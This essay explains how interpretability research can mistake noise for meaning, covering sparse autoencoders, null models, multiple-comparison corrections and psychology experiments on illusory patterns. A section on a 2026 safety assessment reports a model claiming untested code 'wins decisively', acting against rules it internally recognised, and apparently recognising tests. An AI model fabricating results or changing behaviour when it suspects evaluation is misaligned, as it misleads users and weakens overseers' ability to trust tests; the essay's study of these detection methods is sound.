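# How interpretability research can guard against finding meaning in noise

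## What interpretability researchers claim, and three ways a claim can be wrong

Interpretability research studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a modern AI model's architecture and training process, but they don't write the rules it follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. The model can work without anyone understanding how, and usually nobody does. After training, interpretability researchers try to find out what the weights compute and describe it in terms a person can follow.

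Psychologists use the word apophenia for seeing a meaningful pattern or connection in unrelated or random material, such as a voice in radio static. A researcher who looks through thousands of components of a network, hoping to find ones that make sense, can easily make the same mistake. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses about a network as conclusions.

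### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has a list of numbers called activations, and the next layer computes new lists from these. A neuron is a unit that produces one of the numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers talk about "directions" inside a network.

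A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents, such as the text being in Arabic or the subject of the sentence being plural. Researchers looked for the simplest arrangement, one neuron for each feature, but found that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction and only a few features are active at once, the small overlaps between directions cause little interference.

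Researchers disagree about how much of a network fits this picture. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, separates the weak claim that many features are directions from the strong claim that nearly all of them are. It describes the weak claim as well supported and the strong one as speculative. It also points out that researchers often assume, without saying so, that each direction has a single meaning that a person could grasp in isolation. But a direction could work like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who studied only those would struggle to name it.

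### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If features outnumber neurons, researchers need some way to find the directions. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. Each d is a direction in the same space, and the m directions form the dictionary. Usually m is much larger than n. Each f is a number, zero or positive, that measures how strongly its direction is present in this activation. The offset b is the same for every activation.

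An encoder computes the f's from x. In a common version, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where the weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ are values that the encoder learns. Writing x̂ for the whole right-hand side of the first equation, training looks for the values that make this quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is large when the reconstruction is poor. The sum of the f's is large when many entries are active or a few are very active, so keeping it small pushes most entries to zero. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink every f by lengthening every d. The researcher picks λ to balance accuracy and sparsity.

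Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent rather than a feature, because a sparse autoencoder returns latents whatever activations it is given. Showing that a latent matches a feature the network uses takes separate evidence. The DeepMind essay gives an example of a mismatch. Suppose a network represents colored shapes with six features, three for color and three for shape. An autoencoder with spare capacity might instead learn nine latents, one for each combination of color and shape.

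Dictionaries also leave things out. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A latent arrives without a name. To give it one, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, records the latent's f at every token, and sorts the passages from strongest to weakest. A person or another language model then reads the top few dozen, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. (Researchers often go on to score the description by how well it lets a language model predict where the latent is active.)

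The procedure is easy to run and widely used, but Sharkey and colleagues list serious problems with it. It often gives plausible descriptions for arbitrarily chosen directions. In experiments on BERT, an older language model, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection the passages came from.

### Probes, circuits and interventions

A probe starts with a concept the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects labeled examples, such as true and false statements, records the network's activations on each, and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe amounts to a direction in activation space.

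A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Activations also have so many dimensions that a probe can fit an accidental correlation in its training examples. Early studies often lacked proper comparisons, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

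A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers say carries out a particular behavior. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Part of the explanation involves attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that came after it. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by how closely it reproduces the whole network's behavior on the task, and by whether it includes components the task doesn't need or leaves out necessary ones.

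Evidence for a circuit usually comes from interventions, in which the researcher removes or replaces an activation while the network is running and observes the output. For example, one can run a model on "the capital of France is" and replace the activation at one location with the corresponding activation from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that location carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test for information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

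### An invented latent, and some statistics

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model and looks at the twenty passages that most strongly activate one of its latents. Six of them describe someone deceiving someone else, so the researcher labels the latent "deception".

The null hypothesis is that the effect of interest is absent. Here, it would be that the latent has nothing to do with deception, so its top twenty passages should involve deception about as often as twenty drawn at random. If one passage in ten in the collection involves deception, the top twenty would then contain two such passages on average.

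The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one the researcher saw, if the null hypothesis were true. For six or more deception passages out of twenty, it is about 0.011, or one in ninety. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the label was before the test.

A false positive is a finding of an effect where there is none. Many fields accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05. Under that rule, a researcher who tests effects that do not exist will still report about one in twenty of them as real.

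### Chance, wrong source, wrong name

The figure of one in ninety applies only if the researcher chose this latent and this theme before looking. The dictionary might contain 16,000 latents, and if none of them had anything to do with deception, about 180 would still have six or more deception passages in their top twenty. The researcher also noticed the deception theme while reading, and might as easily have noticed cooking or grief. So the pattern may be *chance*. A chance pattern would recur in fresh passages only by another coincidence, so the researcher can check by writing the label down, drawing fresh passages and counting again, with an allowance for how many latents and themes could have been picked.

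Now suppose the pattern does repeat, and the passages that activate the latent most strongly in each new collection still feature liars. The pattern is real, but it may have the *wrong source*. Passages about deception share words such as "lied", "pretended" and "secretly". Even a network with random weights gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so passages that share words can have related activations before any training. A sparse autoencoder trained on those activations might find a latent with much the same top passages. The pattern would then reflect English prose and the way the architecture passes words along, and would not be evidence of anything the model learned.

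Testing on fresh text cannot expose this error, because fresh text contains the same words. A null model can, because it is a version of the network, the data or the method with the claimed structure removed. The obvious one here is the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, collects cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods gave plausible-looking explanations of random networks. According to the paper, this problem is more fundamental than the one in the salmon study, where a standard correction for the number of comparisons was enough. If an analysis finds the same feature in a random network, the trained network may still have that feature, but the analysis cannot show whether it does.

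Suppose, finally, that latent 2,917 has no counterpart in randomized networks, and that switching it off changes what the model writes. Then the model learned the latent and uses it, but the latent may still have the *wrong name*. Perhaps it responds to any statement that conflicts with something earlier in the text. Lies in novels often conflict with earlier text, and may do so blatantly enough to fill the top of the list. Honest corrections, jokes and changes of mind also activate the latent, but they appear further down the list, where nobody looked.

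To catch a wrong name, the researcher has to find texts that fit one of the rival descriptions but not the other. Running the model on an honest correction, which contains a conflict but no deceit, and on a carefully consistent lie, where the reverse is true, would distinguish deceit from conflict. It would not rule out a third description that nobody has thought of, so a wrong name is the hardest of these errors to exclude.

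*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* reports a study of how small models handle relative clauses, which found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to have a narrower role when judged by their strongest examples across the whole dataset. The right name may also lie outside the researcher's vocabulary. Researchers who took apart a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) found that it used Fourier transforms, a method based on waves, where a person would carry.

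The three errors would have different consequences for anyone using latent 2,917 to detect deception by an AI model. If the pattern were due to chance, the detector would have no connection to deception. If the claim were wrong about the source, the detector would respond to words like "lied" and could miss a model that deceived without them. If the claim were wrong about the name, the detector would flag honest corrections and miss well-concealed lies.

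### Internal readings in a 2026 safety assessment

AI developers already use evidence of this sort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, experimented with sparse autoencoder latents in an alignment assessment, the part of its safety testing that looks for harmful or dishonest tendencies. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes work with a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and produces a written explanation of it. A Claude-based investigator program used this tool to read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. It searched for places where the model's internal state differed from what it had written or went beyond its behavior. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Claude sorted the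 findings into groups, which people then reviewed.

The patterns included omitting a caveat that the model internally treated as important and taking an action that it internally represented as against the rules. Anthropic concluded that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and that none indicated "significant misalignment concerns". Readings of activations thus support a claim about the model's safety.

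In a coding session where the model could not run code, the model's reply included the claim that one version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in its runs. The readings at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which anyone can verify because no run was possible. It is harder to confirm that the model was aware of making the result up. Activations carry information about the preceding conversation, and the tool might have picked up the absence of a run from that.

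The other example is a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, in which the model behaved well. Nothing in the prompt or the replies mentioned grading, yet one reading described the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". The model may have treated the conversation as a test, or its activations may have reflected only that the text resembled synthetic conversations, in which case "graded exercise" is the wrong name. Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test, which weakly supports Anthropic's interpretation.

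Researchers have since turned readings like these into statistics. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives the figures for the next model, Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior. A reader would also need to know how often the same procedure gives a 6 or more when the model has no such awareness.

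## Psychology experiments on seeing patterns in noise

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia (*Apophänie*) in a 1958 book about the beginnings of schizophrenia, which he had observed among German soldiers during the Second World War. He called the first phase the trema, after an actor's stage fright, because patients feel that something is about to happen but cannot tell what. Neutral events and remarks start to seem significant, often as messages about the patient. As *Do delusions have and give meaning?* recounts, the delusion may then arrive as an "aha" experience that relieves the tension.

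Psychologists now use the word for healthy people too. Its best-known visual form is pareidolia, seeing a face or another familiar thing in something ambiguous, such as a cloud. Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016), in *You Don't See What I See*, showed a non-clinical sample of 197 people noisy images, only some of which contained a hidden picture. People who scored higher on positive schizotypy, a set of personality traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia, were more inclined to see something meaningful. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, similarly found that people who saw patterns in random coin tosses were more likely to believe in conspiracies and the supernatural.

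These are correlations across people. To find out where an illusory pattern comes from, psychologists have to control what people look at and what they expect to find.

### A letter that was never there

Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers white noise, in which the shade of every pixel is random. Observers were told that half of the images contained a letter S, well hidden in the noise, but none of the images did, as Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*. Each observer answered yes or no to 20,000 images.

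The analysis relies on the fact that some random images look slightly more like an S than others. Suppose each pixel is either white (+1) or black (−1), and that the observer compares the image with a mental template of an S and says yes if the match is good enough. One pixel makes almost no difference to any single answer. Over thousands of images, though, a pixel that is white in the template will be white a little more often in the images the observer accepts than in those the observer rejects. So for each pixel one calculates

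(average over the "yes" images) − (average over the "no" images)

and displays the results as a picture. If the observer had answered at random, the two averages would differ only by chance and the picture would show no shape. Instead, an S appeared for every participant. Since the noise contained no letter, the shape must have come from the observers' own idea of an S.

Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, point out that experiments this long usually have fewer than five participants, so it is hard to say how far the results generalize. Gosselin and Schyns also smoothed the picture, which assumes that the template has no fine detail. The S in the average doesn't prove that anybody *saw* an S. An observer who saw only noise, but expected a letter in half the images, might accept the most S-like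 ones and produce the same picture. The evidence for an illusion comes from the observers' reports. Gosselin and Schyns write that the observers "firmly believed" that they perceived the letter.

For interpretability, the averaging may matter more than the illusion. No single image contained an S, but the average of the accepted images did, because the observer had selected them for looking like one. A researcher might similarly browse 16,000 latents and keep the thirty that seem related to deception. Those thirty will fit together well and match the researcher's idea of deception, but they would do so to some extent even if the latents were meaningless. Their coherence is therefore poor evidence that the network has a concept of deception.

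### Clinicians and students report the same links

White noise is an extreme case. Interpretability researchers often read text and look for things that occur together, which is closer to a task that Chapman and Chapman studied in the 1960s. Chapman used the term "illusory correlation" for cases where people report a correlation between two kinds of events that are unrelated, less strongly related than reported, or related in the opposite direction.

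*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) summarizes Chapman and Chapman's 1967 study of the Draw-a-Person test, in which a psychologist infers personality traits from how someone draws human figures. Chapman and Chapman asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. Of these clinicians, 91% reported that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% that a large or emphasized head indicated intelligence. Earlier studies had failed to support these connections.

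In the second part of the experiment, students looked through a set of drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. Chapman and Chapman had assigned the statements at random, so that each symptom appeared once with every drawing. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians, including the one between eyes and suspicion. They can't have learned this from the drawings, so they presumably already associated wide eyes with suspicion. This makes it hard to believe that the clinicians had noticed something in their patients that the studies had missed.

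In 1969 Chapman and Chapman got the same result with the Rorschach inkblot test and supposed signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) extended the method to handwriting samples paired at random with invented personality profiles.

Training doesn't seem to offer much protection. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham with the MMPI, a personality questionnaire whose scales have names such as "Depression". Participants studied pairings of scale names with ten statements about behavior, arranged so that no statement was paired with one scale more often than another. Undergraduates still reported a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine. This single comparison can't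 establish that expertise makes people worse, but the course evidently didn't stop the graduate students from seeing links that weren't there.

One reason people make this mistake is that they attend to the cases where both things occur and neglect the rest. Four counts are necessary to tell whether two things go together. Here they are for an invented latent and 10,000 passages from crime novels:

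| | Passage involves deception | Passage does not |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 60 | 140 |
| Latent inactive | 2,940 | 6,860 |

Deception occurs in 30% of the passages in either row, so the latent carries no information about it. But someone who reads only the passages that activate the latent will find sixty about deception, which feels like a lot. Researchers usually name a latent by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, which leaves out the bottom row, so they have to collect those passages separately to make the comparison.

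### Does losing control make people see patterns?

Some states of mind may make people more likely to impose patterns on what they see. *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported that, across six experiments, participants who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise and to find false correlations in stock market information. They were also more superstitious and more suspicious. According to Medical Xpress (2008), people who first wrote about a situation they couldn't control were more inclined to believe that a superstition had affected how a story turned out. When another story described an employee who failed to get a promotion, people who felt powerless tended to blame private conversations between coworkers and the boss. The effect shrank when participants had a chance to affirm their own values.

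The evidence for this theory has not held up well, though the theory would be easy to apply to a researcher who faces a huge and baffling network. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven experiments. Three measured magical thinking, one belief in conspiracies, one paranormal beliefs, and two the tendency to detect a living agent. Threatening people's sense of control had no detectable effect on any of them. A failure to find an effect can mean that a study was too small, so van Elk and Lodder also used Bayesian statistics, which can measure support for the null hypothesis, and found evidence that there was no effect. When they redid a recent meta-analysis of the field, they found strong signs of publication bias, with journals apparently publishing the studies that found an effect and not the others.

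These were variations on the original experiments, so a defender could argue that the effect depends on the task or the situation. *Lacking Control*, a pair of follow-up experiments, did find that people who lacked control saw more illusory patterns in negative circumstances and fewer in positive ones. An exception like this could be real, but psychologists, including those who study false patterns, should also expect to find one by chance if they try several ways to divide up noisy data.

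### The hot hand, or how to miss a real pattern

They can also make the opposite mistake. Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this with 26 college players. Most took 100 shots, from a distance where they were expected to make about half. On average they made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row, and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Most researchers agreed for three decades.

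Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the measured hit percentages after a streak of hits and after a streak of misses should differ, even if shots are independent and the chance of a hit is the same in both cases. Their simplest example has three flips of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, they calculate the proportion of heads among the flips that come right after heads.

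| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, but two of them have no flip to record. The average over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

which is less than one half, even though the coin has no memory. The table contains eight recorded flips, of which four are heads, so pooling the flips gives exactly one half. The trouble comes from working out a proportion for each sequence and then averaging the proportions. HHH has two recorded heads and HTT only one recorded tail, yet both sequences count equally. Heads tend to bunch together in the same sequence, because each one (except the last flip) makes the next flip eligible too, so a typical head gets less weight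 than a typical tail.

Gilovich and colleagues calculated percentages for each player and averaged them, so their test had the same bias. Over 100 shots, a player with a 50% hit rate and no hot hand should appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three straight hits than after three straight misses. The players shot 3 points better after hits on average, and the gap rose to 13 points when Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 percentage points ahead of the median one in the 2015–16 season. Of the 25 players with enough streaks to measure, 19 had corrected figures that pointed toward a hot hand.

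Researchers can avoid the bias without calculating it by shuffling the order of a player's hits and misses many times and measuring the gap in each shuffled sequence in the same way. The shuffled sequences have the same bias but no real streaks, so they are a suitable null model. This check gave a similar result.

Players may also be better judges than the "illusion" verdict implied. In another experiment by the same economists, semiprofessional players ranked their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three hits, without having watched those shots. The rankings agreed fairly well with the measured improvement, with a correlation of 0.6.

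Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) doubted that the question was settled. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, they reanalyzed the 1985 data and corrected for testing 26 players, each of whom gives a chance of a false positive. After this correction, only one player was consistently streaky: "Shooter 109", who at one stage missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. Gilovich and colleagues had noticed the case but remarked that one significant result out of 26 might be due to chance. With a p-value of 0.0001, it was far too extreme for that. Without Shooter 109, most of the evidence for a hot hand in the group disappeared.

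The experiment was too small to show whether the others had a hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano consider a case where half of all players shoot 3.8 percentage points better than usual after three hits and 3.8 worse after three misses. Their formula implies that an experiment would need roughly 17,000 shots for an 80% chance of detecting this. The 1985 study had about 2,500, and the three other controlled experiments they examined were also too small. The answer also depends on what counts as a streak. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) reports that the same shots favor chance over a hot hand that begins after one hit, but favor a hot hand over chance if it begins after two or three.

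So at least some players are streaky some of the time, and it is still unclear whether fans exaggerate how streaky they are. The belief that streaks were "only noise" had rested on a faulty baseline and a small sample. A skeptic of interpretability could make either mistake when a proposed feature scores no better than a baseline. The baseline may be too high (choosing a null model is difficult for networks too), or the researcher may have collected too few examples to detect a modest effect.

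### From students and drawings to researchers and activations

None of these participants were looking at neural networks. Their tasks most resemble interpretability work when a researcher reads a list of passages and names what they share. Like Chapman and Chapman's students, the researcher expects certain ideas to belong together, and the students' expectations were apparently enough to produce false links. The students at least saw all the drawings, whereas a researcher who reads only the passages that activate a latent most strongly never sees the cases that could count against a label.

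But the experiments can't tell us how many published labels are false. The psychologists had removed the pattern in advance, so any pattern that participants reported was an error. A trained network contains a good deal of real structure, and the proportion of false labels depends on how much. Suppose a researcher finds a convincing theme in 90% of latents that have a simple meaning and in 50% of those that don't. If four latents in five have a simple meaning, about 12% of the resulting labels will be false. If only one in five does, the figure is 69%. (These numbers are invented, and the true ones probably differ between networks and between researchers.)

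Interpretability researchers also have better tools than the students did. The students gave their impressions after looking through the drawings, but a simple tally would have shown that the links weren't there. A researcher can count examples, test a claim on new text, or change an activation and observe the output. The experiments are a reason to run these checks, but they have little bearing on a claim that has already passed them. They also don't apply directly to labels that a language model wrote. The model may have absorbed the same expected links from human writing, but experiments on people can't show whether it did.

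Warning researchers to be careful probably isn't enough. Watts and colleagues report that telling people about a related bias, the tendency to see past events as predictable, mostly failed to reduce it. They knew of no similar research on illusory correlation, but they cite one more hopeful result from 2011, in which people had fewer illusions once they understood the conditions that produce them.

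A more direct test would be to give interpretability researchers lists of passages, some from real latents and some drawn at random, without telling them which is which. The share of random lists they confidently labeled would measure how often they see a theme in noise. The test would also need lists with a known theme, because otherwise a researcher who refused to label anything would get a perfect score.

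## How many possible analyses produce false findings

Even a researcher who judges every result correctly can report patterns that aren't there, because a long enough search through noise will turn some up. Much of what scientists know about this problem comes from psychology and brain imaging. Brain imaging is especially similar to interpretability because its researchers also take thousands of measurements from a system they don't understand and look for the few that mean something.

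### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented a poster titled *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* at the Human Brain Mapping conference in June 2009, as Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* recounts. They had put a dead salmon in a scanner, shown it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

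The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. It divides the head into small boxes called voxels and records a signal from each every few seconds. For each voxel, Bennett and colleagues tested whether the signal was higher during the photographs than during the rests between them. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were active, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters inside the salmon's brain cavity.

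Even at a threshold of 0.001, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. Neighboring voxels share much of their noise, so finding several false positives side by side is unsurprising. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, they found no active voxels, even after relaxing the corrected threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.25.

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Every major fMRI software package included a correction for it, but many researchers didn't use one. The journal version of the salmon study found a correction in 74% of the relevant papers that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, but in only 9 of 42 studies (21%) at one conference poster session. Researchers who skipped the correction often relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, the same method that had found activity in the salmon.

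### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of a thousand passages of text, then tests whether each latent in a sparse autoencoder is more active in the "heads" passages than in the "tails" passages. No latent can have anything to do with the coin. But if the dictionary has 16,384 latents and the threshold is 0.05, the researcher should expect

16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

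latents to pass. (Hartman, in *Dead Salmons of Interpretability*, offers an interactive notebook in which readers can run searches like this on pure noise and move the threshold themselves.)

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. Each test then has at most that probability of a false positive, so the probability of at least one false positive across all 16,384 tests, called the familywise error rate, is at most 5%.

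The invented "deception" latent, with six deception passages among its top twenty, had a p-value of 0.011, far above the new threshold. It would have needed eleven such passages to meet it. If the researcher had also been willing to accept any of a hundred other themes, each as common as deception, the number of possible findings would be a hundred times larger, but the latent would need only thirteen. A strong pattern can therefore remain significant after a very large search, but weak, real patterns usually don't. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for neighboring voxels and for latents with overlapping meanings.

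Many researchers would accept a few false positives in exchange for missing less. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the reported findings. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with the limit k × q / m, where m is the number of tests and q is the false discovery rate the researcher will tolerate. The procedure finds the *last* p-value that is within its limit and accepts it along with everything above it. Here is an invented example with ten latents and q = 0.05:

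| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | no |

An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept six latents, and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 would accept two. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts five, including the fourth, even though its p-value is above its own limit. This makes sense because raising the threshold from the fourth p-value to the fifth lowers the estimated proportion of false positives. At the fifth p-value, 0.024, ten tests of nonexistent effects would produce 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives on average. Five latents pass, so the estimated proportion of false ones is 0.24 / 5, or about 5%. At the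 fourth p-value, the proportion is slightly higher, at 0.22 / 4.

The 5% applies to the whole list, so a researcher who finds a hundred latents this way and then writes about the three most intriguing has no such guarantee for those three.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a different method of controlling the false discovery rate to Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents that had the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews. Each was paired with a synthetic "knockoff", a random variable built to have the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to whether the review was positive. A regression predicted the sentiment from both latents and knockoffs. A latent counted as a discovery if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a sufficient margin. The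 number of knockoffs whose weights exceeded their latents' by the same margin gave an estimate of how many discoveries were due to luck. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

The results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and the regression tends to drop a latent that carries the same information as another. The limit on false discoveries also depends on a model of how latents are distributed. Enkhbayar used a bell curve, which only roughly fits quantities that are usually zero. The experiment also covered only one model, one dataset and one random seed.

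### The garden of forking paths

Both corrections require the researcher to know how many tests there were. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this number can be large even for a researcher who ran only one test.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a latent responds to deception, and could measure its activation either at the last token of each passage or as an average over all tokens. The researcher plots both, notices that the average separates honest from deceptive passages better, and tests the average. If the latent has nothing to do with deception and the two measures are independent, the probability of a p-value below 0.05 is

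1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

Someone who runs both tests and hides the worse one would have the same false-positive rate. That would be p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant. The researcher in the example did not p-hack and might sincerely say that the average was the natural choice, but would have found the last token just as natural if the plot had looked different.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. In response to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test this one hypothesis and had not searched the data for a positive result. Gelman and Loken believe them. But a difference in only red or only pink, or an effect in only one of the two samples, would also have supported the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle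 with all other days. A similar study published in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Each choice is reasonable, and the researchers could have chosen differently if the data had looked different.

Gelman and Loken argue that it's fair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value is a statement about data the researcher didn't see. Calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, therefore thinks the American Statistical Association didn't go far enough when it asked scientists to disclose how many analyses they had conducted.

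Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with the argument that a paper *should* depend on what the data show, but they point out that accepting it means giving up the p-value, because p < 0.05 would no longer mean that chance produces a result this strong less than 5% of the time. They also say that forking paths matter much less when effects are large and measurements precise. Interpretability researchers can often achieve this more easily than psychologists, because they can run another ten thousand prompts through a model in an afternoon.

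### What four flexible choices can do

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrated the problem with an experiment on 20 undergraduates. Some listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles, and others to an instrumental track. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger, by birth date, than the others (p = 0.040).

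Simmons and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect to measure how often flexible analysis produces false positives. Each experiment began with 20 observations per group, and a single planned test would have given a false positive 5% of the time. They then gave the simulated researcher four kinds of freedom, one at a time. Measuring two related outcomes, and testing each one as well as their average, gave a false positive rate of 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group if the first test was not significant gave 7.7%. The option of adjusting for gender gave 11.7%, and the option of dropping any one of three conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four freedoms would get at least one significant result in 60.7% of experiments. With a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, the rate was still 21.5%.

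These figures apply to a researcher who tries every permitted analysis and accepts a significant result from any of them. A researcher who makes each choice once, after looking briefly at the data, will usually have a false-positive rate between 5% and 61%. But most studies involve more than four choices. Simmons and colleagues checked how about 30 psychology articles discarded reaction times that were "too fast", and found cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among others.

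### Seventy teams and one dataset

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of flexible analysis on real data rather than in simulations. They gave 70 research teams the same fMRI recordings of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team had up to 100 days to analyze the data as it normally would and report, yes or no, whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses, such as that a particular brain region was more active when a larger gain was on offer.

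No two teams used the same procedure. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others, only about 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would be 50%. At least four teams found a significant effect for every hypothesis, so anyone who wanted a positive result could have gotten one by copying a procedure that real researchers use.

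All the teams had corrected for the number of voxels, which accounts for the multiple tests within an analysis but not for the choice between analyses.

The teams' intermediate results agreed more than their conclusions did. Before applying a threshold, each team had a map of how strongly every voxel responded. Most of these maps were similar, but even teams with very similar maps gave different answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, as several teams set up their statistical model incorrectly and produced maps that were nearly the reverse of everyone else's.

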